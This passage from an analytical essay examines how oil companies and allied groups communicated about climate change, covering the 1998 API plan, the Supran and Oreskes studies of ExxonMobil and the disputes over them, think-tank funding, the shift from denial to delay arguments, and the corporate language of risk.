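In April 1998, four months after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a group meeting at the API's Washington office drafted a "Global Climate Science Communications Plan". The group included people from Exxon, Chevron, Southern Company and several think tanks, among them the George C. Marshall Institute.

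The plan defined victory as getting average citizens to "understand" uncertainties in climate science and making those uncertainties part of the "conventional wisdom". It also aimed for news coverage to reflect "balance" and for people who supported Kyoto on the basis of existing science to appear out of touch with reality. None of these conditions depended on the results of research, so the plan could have succeeded even if scientists had become more certain.

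To reach this goal, they proposed to recruit and train five scientists without a long record in the climate debate to speak to reporters and on talk radio. They put the cost of the media work at $600,000, excluding paid advertising, and asked for another $5 million over at least two years for a data centre that would supply material to politicians and journalists. They named the API and the Edison Electric Institute as possible funders, and the Marshall Institute and other think tanks as possible distributors of the money. They planned to measure progress partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

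The *New York Times* published the story within weeks. Participants confirmed that the document was genuine but said it was a draft the industry had not yet approved or paid for. No public record shows that anyone carried out the plan as written. Critics point out that ExxonMobil later funded several of the think tanks involved. The funding fits the plan, but the company may also have funded those groups because it had long agreed with them.

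Newspapers were already providing much of the balance that the drafters wanted. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 53 per cent, reporters gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were causing warming and that natural variation could explain it. In another 35 per cent, they gave both views but stressed the human role. The industry could not have produced this pattern alone, since reporters balanced their stories on most subjects. But to balance a climate story they needed someone credible to take the other side, and the front groups and think tanks kept such people available.

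### What ExxonMobil told different readers

ExxonMobil responded to the 2015 newspaper investigations by publishing a list of its research and inviting people to read its documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes accepted the invitation in a 2017 study of 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including 36 advertorials from the *New York Times* and everything on the company's list that they could find. They recorded whether each document acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused, expressed doubt about it, did both or took no position. They also recorded whether it presented warming as serious and whether it presented warming as solvable.

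They treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable until 1995, the years in which the IPCC reached those conclusions. They counted only later doubt against the company. The table shows the results.

| Type of document | Examined | Took a position on human-caused warming | Share of these that acknowledged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
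| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 per cent) expressed doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil wrote, "The science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In 2000 ExxonMobil illustrated another, "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who produced the data, called this "very misleading", because one patch of the Atlantic does not represent the planet.

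The 80 per cent figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 61 per cent of those documents both acknowledge and doubt human-caused warming, and only 17 per cent simply acknowledge it. The allowance is fair, since nearly all of the internal documents date from before 1990, but the 80 per cent figure does not show how much uncertainty Exxon's staff expressed at the time. The papers in scientific journals are a better comparison with the advertorials, because company scientists were publishing them in the same years. Supran and Oreskes estimate that such papers had tens to hundreds of readers each, whereas the newspapers may have had millions.

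The results for solvability are less convincing. The researchers had a code for doubt that warming could be solved but none for confidence that it could. They also counted as doubt the argument that cutting emissions would cost more than it was worth, a policy claim that a person could make while accepting all of the science.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for it, written it and published it. The company also said its statements had always been consistent with its understanding of climate science. It then hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University who wrote a textbook on content analysis that Supran and Oreskes had cited.

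Neuendorf judged the study unreliable and its conclusion unsupported. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* sets out her objections. She argued that the people who sort documents should not know what a study is looking for, but here the investigators had sorted them themselves. One of them, Oreskes, had written on Twitter in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company for years in which they were separate, and noted that sorting documents cannot show how they affected readers. Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* notes that her paper disclosed ExxonMobil's payment.

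In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, published a comment in the journal that had carried the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports that he repeated the complaint about Exxon and Mobil. He added that the study covered only a tiny fraction of Mobil's advertorials, which the environmental group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked".

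In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that most advertorials had nothing to do with climate and that Swarup had not disputed how they classified any of the 187 documents. They also pointed out that Swarup had cited Neuendorf's review without mentioning that ExxonMobil had paid for it or that she had written it to help defend the company in court. They accused him of attacking researchers' motives because he could not refute their findings, although their own reply relies partly on who paid Neuendorf.

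They addressed the objections more directly in an addendum published the same month. They searched a newspaper archive and gathered 1,448 advertisements from 1924 to 2013. Student assistants filtered out most of the irrelevant ones, and the authors classified the rest. This gave them 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, up from 26. Of these, 72 per cent expressed doubt that humans were causing warming, and 21 per cent acknowledged that they were.

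Swarup's complaint about selection was therefore partly justified. The share expressing doubt fell by nine percentage points, and the 13 additional advertorials were much more evenly divided than the original 26. But doubt was still by far the most common position, and the gap between the advertorials and the journal papers was still very large.

The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999 is more serious. Before the merger, the advertorials were Mobil's and the internal documents were almost all Exxon's, so comparing them cannot show that either company contradicted itself. The addendum avoids this problem by comparing what the merged company told the public with what its own scientists published. Between 2000 and 2004, ExxonMobil ran 16 advertorials that took a position, and 12 of them expressed doubt, while its scientists were publishing papers that took human-caused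 warming for granted.

The case against each company for the years before the merger rests on other documents. In a 1983 status report, Mobil staff noted that burning fossil fuels might warm the planet by 3 to 6 °F and that "urgent national concern" could lead to restrictions on fuel use. Mobil also gave Columbia University $25,000 a year in the early 1990s for work on climate models, and a Mobil employee wrote the coalition's primer. In 1996, Exxon published a pamphlet that called the effect of fossil fuels on the climate an "unproven theory".

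Neuendorf's point about the sorting still applies, because in 2020 the authors again classified the advertorials' positions themselves. They had agreed with each other on 89 per cent of a test sample in 2017, but two people with the same outlook can agree and both be biased. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, their 2017 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that objectivity requires sound methods and a willingness to change one's mind, not an absence of opinions. They also published the passages behind each classification, which is a better safeguard because ExxonMobil could have paid someone neutral to repeat the exercise.

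Neuendorf was also right that the study contains no evidence about readers. It supports the claim that the company's advertising misrepresented the science, but not the claim that Americans believed the advertising.

### Who paid

The known campaigns cost little by the industry's standards. ICE planned to spend about half a million dollars, and Revkin put the Global Climate Coalition's 1997 budget at $1.68 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, calculated in *Smoke, Mirrors & Hot Air* (2007) that ExxonMobil gave nearly $16 million to 43 organisations between 1998 and 2005. Some of that money paid for work on other subjects. ExxonMobil's profit in 2005 alone was about $36 billion.

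Larger figures, such as Brulle's $900 million a year, count think tanks' total income, not just what they spent on climate. From 2003 to 2010, he could trace $558 million in foundation grants to the groups he studied. He found that foundations linked to ExxonMobil and the Koch family, who own a large oil and chemicals business, were major funders until 2007 but then largely disappeared from the public record. Over the same period, the share of traceable money that came through Donors Trust and a sister fund grew to about a quarter.

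Donors Trust is a donor-advised fund. A donor gives it money and recommends a recipient, and the fund makes the grant in its own name. The public can see that Donors Trust paid, but not who supplied the money. Brulle's figures cannot show whether the earlier funders moved their giving to Donors Trust or stopped giving.

The Yale sociologist Justin Farrell studied whether funding was related to what these groups wrote. For *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change* (2016), he gathered 40,785 texts that 164 organisations had produced between 1993 and 2013. He classed an organisation as corporate-funded if it had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations. He then used software to identify themes in the texts from words that tended to occur together. Corporate-funded organisations were more likely to produce polarising texts on climate change. Their themes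 also diverged from those of the other groups over time, with more attention to topics such as natural climate cycles and the benefits of carbon dioxide.

Farrell argues that corporate money influenced the content. His data fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations had chosen groups that already held these views and helped them publish more. Either way, the money would have made the arguments more prominent. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) dismisses what appears to be this study by pointing out that Rockefeller money helped pay for it, but does not challenge the analysis of the texts.

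Much of the money remains untraceable. American private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, but companies that give directly to a think tank don't have to disclose it. Trade associations don't have to publish how much each member pays or how much of the dues goes to climate campaigns. ExxonMobil has long published lists of its larger donations, which is one reason it appears so often in this research. A company that gave as much but published nothing would hardly appear at all. Some of the untraced money probably came from ordinary supporters with no stake in fossil fuels.

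## How did the argument move from denial to delay?

On 19 May 1997, seven months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, BP's chief executive John Browne said at Stanford University that leading scientists had reached "an effective consensus" that people were influencing the climate. BP belonged to the API and had supported the Global Climate Coalition, both of which still disputed that conclusion. Other large oil companies later conceded the same point, and the argument over binding limits moved to cost, timing and fairness.

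### BP, Shell and Exxon part ways

In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) said that "large elements of uncertainty" remained about the causes of warming, and even more about its consequences. The coalition had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait, but Browne thought governments should consider policy as a precaution once "the possibility cannot be discounted", without waiting for proof.

He was much more cautious about how to respond. He called drastic limits on carbon emissions "dramatic, sudden and surely wrong", arguing that they would damage economic growth and discriminate against developing countries. He wanted gradual steps and preferred markets to "regulation alone". BP would control its own emissions, fund research, help conserve forests in Bolivia and aim for $1 billion in solar sales within a decade. He said solar power would add to oil and gas rather than replace them. He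 expected world oil demand to grow from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million in ten years, and said efficient companies would find this "very profitable".

Browne's firmest promise, to monitor and control BP's own emissions, covered less than a tenth of the carbon from its business and products. By his figures, BP's operations and chemical plants released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year. Fuel burned by its customers brought the total to about 95 million tonnes, or 1 per cent of all human emissions. For the rest, Browne spoke of a "substantial reduction" over time and gave no date.

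Even so, others in the industry saw the speech as a defection. "He's out of the church," an unnamed industry figure told the Los Angeles Times (*Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*). Browne recalled in a later lecture that some environmental groups accused BP of greenwash, or advertising good deeds to distract from its main business (Centre for Climate Change Economics and Policy, *A fractured future*).

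BP also left the Global Climate Coalition, although sources disagree about when. *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?* (Van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, 2001), a business school case based partly on interviews, dates the exit to 1996, before the speech. Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member* dates it to 1998.

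Shell's departure is better documented. Its American subsidiary had stayed in the coalition after the parent group backed the Kyoto targets. In April 1998 Mark Moody-Stuart, chairman of Shell's British parent company, announced that Shell would not renew its subscription because its differences with the coalition over the targets were "irreconcilable", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (1998). Backing the targets went further than accepting the science, since Kyoto's limits were binding. Texaco left in 2000 but denied any fundamental disagreement with the coalition, so leaving did not always mean that a company had changed its mind.

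Exxon changed later and less completely. In early 1998 its website still said that the climate was too variable and complex for anyone to tell whether human activity was reliably linked to future warming. In 1999 Brian Flannery, co-author of the accurate 1985 projections and by then a manager of Exxon's science strategy, wrote that the company did not believe uncertainty was "an excuse for doing nothing". Van den Hove and colleagues date the softer line to the end of 1998, and also cite as evidence a 2000 advertorial that acknowledged possible "long-term risks" from climate change. But the same advertorial, "Unsettled Science", disputed the science with the misleading graph of the Sargasso Sea. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, four years before the company's last known public doubts about the causes of warming.

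Delay arguments were already in use by 1997. The coalition's advertisements that year complained that the proposed treaty "isn't Global" and would not work. A reader could accept both points without rejecting any finding of climate science. The coalition was using denial and delay together, and the companies that left it stopped denying the science but kept arguing for delay.

### Why the companies changed

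Stronger evidence is the simplest explanation, and Browne cited the IPCC's 1995 finding. But Exxon's managers could read the same report, so the evidence better explains why denial became harder for everyone than why BP gave it up first.

Politics at home explains more of the difference. European governments were preparing to limit emissions, while the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that bound rich countries without binding developing ones. BP's environmental adviser Klaus Kohlhase listed pressure from governments first among the company's reasons, followed by customers, reputation, employees and unions. *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change* (Levy and Kolk, 2002) also traces conflicting pressures on oil multinationals to their home countries and company histories. Shell's temporary split fits this account, since the European parent accepted Kyoto while the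 American subsidiary still belonged to a group that rejected it.

Reputation mattered more to some companies than to others. Shell rewrote its business principles after facing protests in 1995 over its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage buoy and over human rights in Nigeria. When interviewers asked Flannery whether ExxonMobil's position on climate had affected its business, he answered "No".

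The evidence for legal and investor pressure in these years is weaker. Hermann Ott, a German policy analyst, suggested that companies were worried about what product liability laws would look like in ten or fifteen years, but he was an outsider. Activist shareholders asked Exxon and Mobil to report on their response to warming and their potential liabilities. Their proposals won 5.4 per cent of the vote at Exxon and 5.18 per cent at Mobil, too little to force a change.

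Several people who dealt with BP, including William O'Keefe, the coalition's former chairman, gave the credit to Browne personally. But Peter Walters, an earlier head of BP, doubted Browne's motives, according to The Ecologist's *When a BP boss finally called for action on climate change*. He pointed to Browne's closeness to Tony Blair, who had become prime minister less than three weeks before the speech. Walters was not a neutral judge, because he rejects mainstream climate science and had worked with people who published sceptical literature.

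In *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action* (Murray, 2022), Browne said BP's leaders believed the risk was real and wanted to be "at the table" when others discussed the company's future. Self-interest also favored taking part, because a company that expects regulation can gain by helping to design it, whether or not its managers are worried about the climate. Browne had not asked for more regulation at Stanford, but when asked whether he would have welcomed it in 1997, he replied "Yes, probably", because directors who cut emissions voluntarily risk complaints from shareholders.

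### Counting the arguments

A few speeches and resignations cannot show whether opponents of climate policy in general changed their arguments. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, tried to measure this. They collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 sceptical blogs had published between 1998 and 2020. Trained readers sorted about 87,000 paragraphs by hand, and the researchers used these to teach a computer model to sort 4.6 million more. The model, known as CARDS, assigns claims to five groups:

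- warming is not happening
- people are not causing it
- its effects will not be bad
- the proposed solutions will not work
- climate science, scientists or campaigners are unreliable

In the early years, think tanks attacked solutions about as often as they attacked science and scientists. After 2008, attacks on solutions were consistently more common. The timing suggests the think tanks were responding to politics, since Democrats had won control of Congress and Barack Obama was promising climate legislation. In the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, more than 40 per cent of the think tanks' claims were that climate policy does harm. Attacks on clean energy reached their highest share in 2020, after the price of renewable power had fallen rapidly for years.

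Bloggers turned to policy more often over the last decade of the study, but the largest share of their claims still attacked science and scientists. Among 14 think tanks with usable data, those that relied more on ten major conservative donors made proportionally more attacks on science and fewer on solutions. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result does not support the idea that these donors paid for the turn towards delay.

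These percentages are also easy to misread. Suppose a think tank publishes 40 claims a year that deny warming and 60 that attack solutions. If it then publishes another 100 attacks on solutions each year, the share of denial falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although the think tank denies warming as often as before.

Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, found a similar change in the US Congress when they used a newer version of the classifier on floor speeches from 1994 to 2024. Members were about five times as likely to challenge climate solutions from 2021 onwards as in the mid-2000s. They added these delay arguments to their older ones, and denial did not fall sharply. More than a third of all the contrarian claims concerned the cost of solutions.

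Party mattered far more than local industry. The model estimated a 9.5 per cent chance that a Republican's climate speech would contain a contrarian claim, against 0.77 per cent for a Democrat's. For Democrats whose districts had unusually high fossil fuel employment, the estimate rose only to 1.24 per cent. Campaign contributions from fossil fuel companies were also weakly associated with such claims.

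Other researchers have tried the method on social media. The original model was trained only on sceptics' writing, so it could misclassify ordinary discussion of climate policy as opposition. *Augmented CARDS* (2024) added a first stage that separates supporters of mainstream science from contrarians, then applied the model to Twitter. Conspiracy theories and personal attacks made up about 60 per cent of the climate misinformation there.

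*The New Climate Denial*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, used transcripts from 96 YouTube channels. It reported that denial of warming or its human causes fell from 65 per cent of contrarian claims in 2018 to 30 per cent in 2023. The group called the rest "new denial", but that label also covers attacks on climate science and claims that warming is harmless, so the remaining 70 per cent does not measure delay arguments alone.

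Human readers find this sorting difficult too. In the Congress study, student readers agreed on about 80 per cent of labels, but their agreement scored only 0.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An expert settled the disputed cases. The researchers also warn that their model identifies arguments rather than falsehoods, and that their totals are at best an upper limit on misinformation.

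### Twelve arguments for delay

Lamb and colleagues used four questions to sort the arguments that remain once a speaker accepts the science: whose responsibility is it to act, are transformative changes necessary, is cutting emissions desirable given the costs, and is it still possible? Each argument on their list is a discouraging answer to at least one of these questions. The examples below are theirs.

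| Discouraging answer | Argument | Real example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Others are responsible | Individualism | Yale University: consumption of fossil fuels, "not production, is the root of the climate change problem" |
| | Whataboutism | Nigel Farage, against closing British smelters and steelworks: "We are a nation that produces 1.8 per cent of global carbon dioxide" |
| | Free rider excuse | Josh Manuatu, Australian Young Liberals: "other countries would simply increase their emissions" |
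| Large changes are unnecessary | Technological optimism | Matt Hancock, British health secretary: "I am told that electric planes are on the horizon" |
| | Fossil fuel solutionism | OPEC's secretary general: the industry is "part of the solution to the scourge of climate change" |
| | All talk, little action | British government: "The UK has a world-leading record in tackling climate change" |
| | No sticks, just carrots | Germany's Free Democrats refuse to "prescribe sustainable behaviour through regulations" |
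| Action costs too much | Appeal to social justice | Robert Jenrick, British Treasury minister: an aviation tax would "hammer hard-working families" |
| | Appeal to well-being | Massachusetts Petroleum Council: if fossil fuel use ended tomorrow, "the economic consequences would be catastrophic" |
| | Policy perfectionism | Peter Altmaier, German economy minister, defending a low carbon price: "we also have a responsibility for social peace" |
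| It is too late or too hard | Change is impossible | *New York Times* opinion article: rapid decarbonisation is "scarcely imaginable, much less feasible" |
| | Doomism | *New Yorker* opinion article: "we need to admit that we can't prevent it" |

Lamb said in The Nation's *Big Oil's Delay Tactics Are the New Climate Science Denialism* that he and two colleagues began the list by collecting messages they kept seeing on Twitter. They then asked academics in other fields what they had noticed, and later checked the categories against the Massachusetts testimony and the news coverage. This is a reasonable way to build a catalogue, but it cannot show how often a person who talks about jobs or fairness wants to delay action. People who already regarded the arguments as obstruction chose the examples, and they did not collect a comparison set in which speakers used the same arguments to improve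 a policy.

Some of the categories also overlap. When Coan and his co-authors matched the twelve arguments to their own codes for the Congress study, the appeals to social justice and to well-being both fell under "Policy harms vulnerable members of society". Browne's speech is hard to place too. He pointed out that BP caused only 1 per cent of emissions and transport only 20 per cent of those from fossil fuels, which is how whataboutism usually starts, but he added that this "does not mean we should do nothing".

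### Judging the speaker and the argument

Lamb and colleagues allow that these arguments can be partly true and sincere. In *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action*, a plainer account of the research, Lamb (2020) goes further and says they all contain a grain of truth. But he also defines them as statements with "the purpose, or effect, of limiting action", and the words "or effect" make the definition very broad. If an economist correctly shows that a badly designed fuel tax would hurt poor households, and parliament drops the tax as a result, her statement fits the definition.

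Géraldine Pflieger and Kari De Pryck raised a related objection in 2023. They argued that the meaning of a statement depends on who makes it and in what context, and that a charge of deliberate delay needs evidence about the speaker. A discussion of fairness, for example, may help officials improve a climate policy or help an oil company avoid one.

Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, accept much of this. They separate motive, which nobody can observe, from intent, which they think outsiders can infer from what people do. They suggest asking whether a speaker would lose money from climate policy, acts in ways that contradict their own statements or has a record of contrarian claims. They also ask whether the message combines many delay arguments, leaves it unclear that action is needed or comes from a professional communicator. They admit that the resulting judgement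 is "subjective and imprecise". Their review also includes a Swedish case in which the argument moved the other way, from delay to denial.

These questions are useful for deciding whom to investigate but less useful for judging an argument, because a coal miner with a material interest in keeping his mine open may still be right about what will happen to his town. A fair judgement also requires three questions about the argument itself.

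**Is the claim true?** Sometimes this is quick to check. Lamb and colleagues answer Jenrick by pointing out that a tax on flying is one of the most progressive green taxes, meaning it falls most heavily on people with more money.

Britain produces a small share of the world's carbon dioxide, but countries that each emit less than 2 per cent together produce about a third of the total. A speaker who excuses Britain because its share is small would, to be consistent, have to excuse all of them.

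**Would the speaker accept restraint under any stated condition?** The condition must be specific and achievable. In November 1997 Philippe Jaffré, head of the French oil company Elf, said Elf was ready to cut its emissions by 15 per cent by 2010, but only if "all Nations of the world" adopted the same goal. Nobody at the Kyoto talks was proposing that, and his offer came to nothing.

Someone who says that no limit on fossil fuels would ever be worth the cost fails the last question honestly, because they openly oppose climate policy. The question is more revealing when a speaker claims to support action in principle, because it shows whether their objection could ever be met.

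### Energy poverty as an argument

Governments of poor countries and oil companies both argue that poor people need more energy. Nigeria's government says it needs natural gas to develop the economy and supply electricity. Its argument is hard to judge because the country is both poor and an oil producer. The government looks suspicious when judged by Lamb and Mattila's questions, because it would lose revenue from climate policy and its ministers are professional communicators.

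The claim about need is true. Around 85 million Nigerians have no grid electricity, and the average Nigerian emits roughly a twentieth as much carbon dioxide as the average American. That need does not always make gas the best remedy, since solar panels may reach a remote village sooner. Nigeria's record is also inconsistent, because oil producers there have long burned off gas that could have generated power.

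But in its 2021 pledge under the Paris Agreement, Nigeria promised to keep emissions 20 per cent below their projected level by 2030, or 47 per cent below with foreign support. The government could have set that projection too high, but rich countries could still provide the money and hold Nigeria to the 47 per cent target. Nigeria's argument from poverty is partly a demand for help and can't fairly be dismissed as delay.

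Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, made a similar appeal at an oil industry congress in Beijing in October 1997. He asked governments in the region to help Exxon "resist policies that could strangle economic growth". He was right that growth required energy and that most affordable energy then came from fossil fuels. But negotiators had already agreed that the Kyoto treaty would set no new commitments for developing countries, so it posed little direct threat to growth there.

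Exxon was also inconsistent. In Beijing, Raymond urged developing countries to resist climate policies, while in the United States, the coalition that had Exxon on its board was telling voters that the treaty was unfair because it did not bind those countries. Exxon could hold both positions without contradiction if it opposed all mandatory limits, but then neither poverty in Asia nor fairness to Americans was its deciding reason.

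Raymond wanted an open debate on the science, an analysis of the risks and a careful weighing of costs and benefits before governments made any choice. But he didn't say what result would satisfy him, so Exxon could always say that the debate was unfinished. That omission is a much better reason to call his argument delay than the fact that an oil executive made it.

### Denial returns to the US government

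In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a report by five researchers who disputed mainstream conclusions about the effects of greenhouse gases. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run an oilfield services company, had recruited them. A team of 85 experts wrote a detailed rebuttal. CAAD's *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 06* (2025), a newsletter from a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, used the CARDS software to analyze the report. It found 132 claims that climate science was uncertain or biased. Including claims that warming would do little harm brought the total to more than 200. The rebuttal is better evidence against the report, since the software cannot distinguish a valid point about uncertainty from a misleading one.

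That same month, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. American law requires this finding before the agency can limit these gases from vehicles. The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, relying mainly on the argument that Congress had never given it power over global warming rather than on the Energy Department's science.

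Some officials also disputed the science. *Climate Deniers of the 119th Congress and the Second Trump Administration*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, lists the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, among politicians who have dismissed carbon dioxide as an insignificant part of the atmosphere. Browne had made a similar observation in 1997, that people cause only a small part of all carbon dioxide emissions, but he used it to explain how a small addition can upset a balance. The think tank also counted 119 members of Congress who publicly reject the scientific consensus, more than a fifth of the total. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) warns that this "New Denialism" could prevent broad coalitions for climate action even after a change of government.

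The government rolled back more climate policy than the oil industry asked it to. The API sued in 2024 to overturn federal limits on vehicle emissions, which threatened petrol sales. In January 2026 its president, Mike Sommers, supported repealing the endangerment finding for vehicles but not for stationary sources such as power plants and oil and gas facilities. Companies have a reason to want some federal authority over emissions kept, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that this authority blocks certain lawsuits over their emissions. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, had also urged Donald Trump in November 2024 to keep the United States in the Paris Agreement, but Trump moved to leave it two months later.

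Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, said in a speech published by his office (2025) that every decision of the administration served its "fossil fuel donors and patrons". He cited a White House energy official who had worked for Shell and the refiner Valero and was now offering "white glove service" to keep coal plants and mines open. This is evidence of close ties and of favours to coal, but it does not show that oil companies asked officials to dispute the science. The API did not need officials to do so, because it could oppose the vehicle rules on grounds of cost and consumer choice.

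Some of the pressure to repeal the finding came from think tanks that had never moved from denial to delay. In 2017, one of them, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, petitioned the EPA to reconsider the finding. ExxonMobil had given the institute about $2 million before ending its funding in the mid-2000s.

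## How have companies used the language of risk?

In its 2005 Corporate Citizenship Report, ExxonMobil answered a member of the public who had asked why the company would not recognise that climate change was real. It replied that it "recognizes the risk of climate change and its potential impact". Someone who thought the climate might never change could have said the same, although the reply sounds like agreement. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil’s climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) argues that the company came to rely on such wording as it stopped openly disputing the science. However, people who want faster action also speak of climate risk, with good reason.

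### A reason to act early

People insure their houses against fire even though most houses never burn down. The economist Martin Weitzman applied similar reasoning to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), arguing that a small chance of catastrophe can matter more to a decision than the most likely outcome.

Suppose warming will probably cost the world 3 per cent of its income but has a small chance of destroying most of it. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people who have less. One simple formula for this measures welfare as −1 ÷ income, so a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose income has halved. The table shows the largest share of income worth giving up to remove the whole danger, based on these invented figures.

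| Chance of catastrophe | Income left if it happens | Worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50.5% |

In the third row, the expected loss of welfare is the same as with a guaranteed income of 1 ÷ (0.99/0.97 + 0.01/0.10), or about 89 per cent of the original, so the one-in-a-hundred danger more than triples the sum worth paying.

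Not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be is no reason to pay less. If the last two rows were equally likely, it would be worth giving up 36 per cent of income, which is more than the midpoint between the amounts in those rows. Weitzman showed that if the probabilities of ever-worse outcomes shrink slowly enough (a "fat tail"), the amount worth paying has no upper limit in the model. He concluded that a cost-benefit calculation is unreliable if it leaves out the worst cases, not that people should spend everything on prevention. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on special assumptions about the probabilities and about how strongly people dislike risk.

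The argument is stronger when a mistake is hard to reverse. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a government that waits for proof of the worst case cannot then undo the damage. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk often reason similarly, though they have even less data on the probabilities.

### A way to turn a fact into a possibility

Lung cancer is a risk for any one smoker, because most smokers never get it, but among a million smokers, cigarettes are certain to kill many. Tobacco companies talked about the risk to avoid admitting the certain deaths. Supran and Oreskes recount that the cigarette maker Reynolds used a 1996 training manual to teach recruits to tell journalists that smoking was "a risk factor" but "not a proven cause". The historian Robert Proctor calls this "a kind of legal having-it-both-ways". The companies could say that they had warned their customers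 without admitting that they sold a deadly product.

Climate change allows the same confusion. A flood in a particular town in 2050 is a risk, but the warming and sea level rise that scientists have already measured are not. It therefore helps to check what a speaker is calling a risk. Supran and Oreskes accept that "risk" is the correct word for expected future damage, or for oil reserves that may lose their value.

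### Counting words in ExxonMobil's texts

The 2021 study covers 180 documents: the 32 internal papers and 72 peer-reviewed articles from the researchers' earlier work, and 76 *New York Times* advertorials from 1972 to 2009 that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, serious, or solvable. Software counted words and phrases of up to five words, then compared groups of documents two at a time.

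The researchers used two scores to find distinctive terms. The frequency score is the share of a term's uses that fall in one group, after adjusting for the length of the texts. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that both groups use the term equally often. "Risk" or "risks" appears 46 times in 16,121 words of ExxonMobil's advertorials and three times in 18,020 words of Mobil's from before the 1999 merger, which gives a score of 0.94. (The study's methods section assigns these two totals the other way round, but the published scores are correct only in this order.)

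A frequency score can be extreme for a word that appears only once or twice. The second score, called the log-likelihood ratio or G², gives more weight to common words. It compares the actual counts with those we would expect if both groups used the word at the same rate. For 49 uses, that would be 23.14 in ExxonMobil's texts and 25.86 in Mobil's:

G² = 2 × [46 × ln(46 ÷ 23.14) + 3 × ln(3 ÷ 25.86)] ≈ 50.3

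If each word's appearance were independent of the others, a score above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. But a writer who mentions risk once is likely to mention it again, so the test overstates the statistical significance of the difference. A gap of 46 to three would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

Only one of the three uses of "risk" before Exxon and Mobil merged referred to warming or greenhouse gases. From 2000 onwards, ExxonMobil used the word about once per advertorial, ten times as often as an average article in the same newspaper. Meanwhile, uses of "global warming" fell from 21 to two. The word most closely associated with climate change was "science" in Mobil's advertorials and "risk" in ExxonMobil's.

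ExxonMobil wrote of climate "risk" both when it was disputing the science and when it wasn't, so a reader could not have told its position from the word alone. In 2000 it wrote that climate change "may pose a legitimate long-term risk" in an advertorial that also disputed the science. In 2009 it wrote of "the risks of climate change" without disputing anything.

Supran and Oreskes call the timing "suggestive of a strategic shift". But the earlier advertorials were Mobil's and the later ones came from ExxonMobil, which Exxon's managers ran, so part of the change may be Exxon's style replacing Mobil's. The journalist Steve Coll, whom they quote, provides better evidence of a strategy. He reported that in the mid-2000s ExxonMobil tried to move closer to the scientific consensus "without admitting that any of the corporation's previous positions had been mistaken", because an admission might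 invite lawsuits.

### Consumers and their demand for energy

The researchers also used software to pick out themes, much as Justin Farrell had done with think tanks' texts, and then read the advertorials themselves to identify the main frames. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and leaves out others. They found three:

- **Scientific Uncertainty:** warming is unproven and needs more research.
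- **Socioeconomic Threat:** binding policies such as the Kyoto Protocol endanger prosperity, so measures should be voluntary.
- **Fossil Fuel Savior:** warming is an unavoidable risk of meeting people's demand for energy, which will require fossil fuels for decades, and technology will eventually solve the problem.

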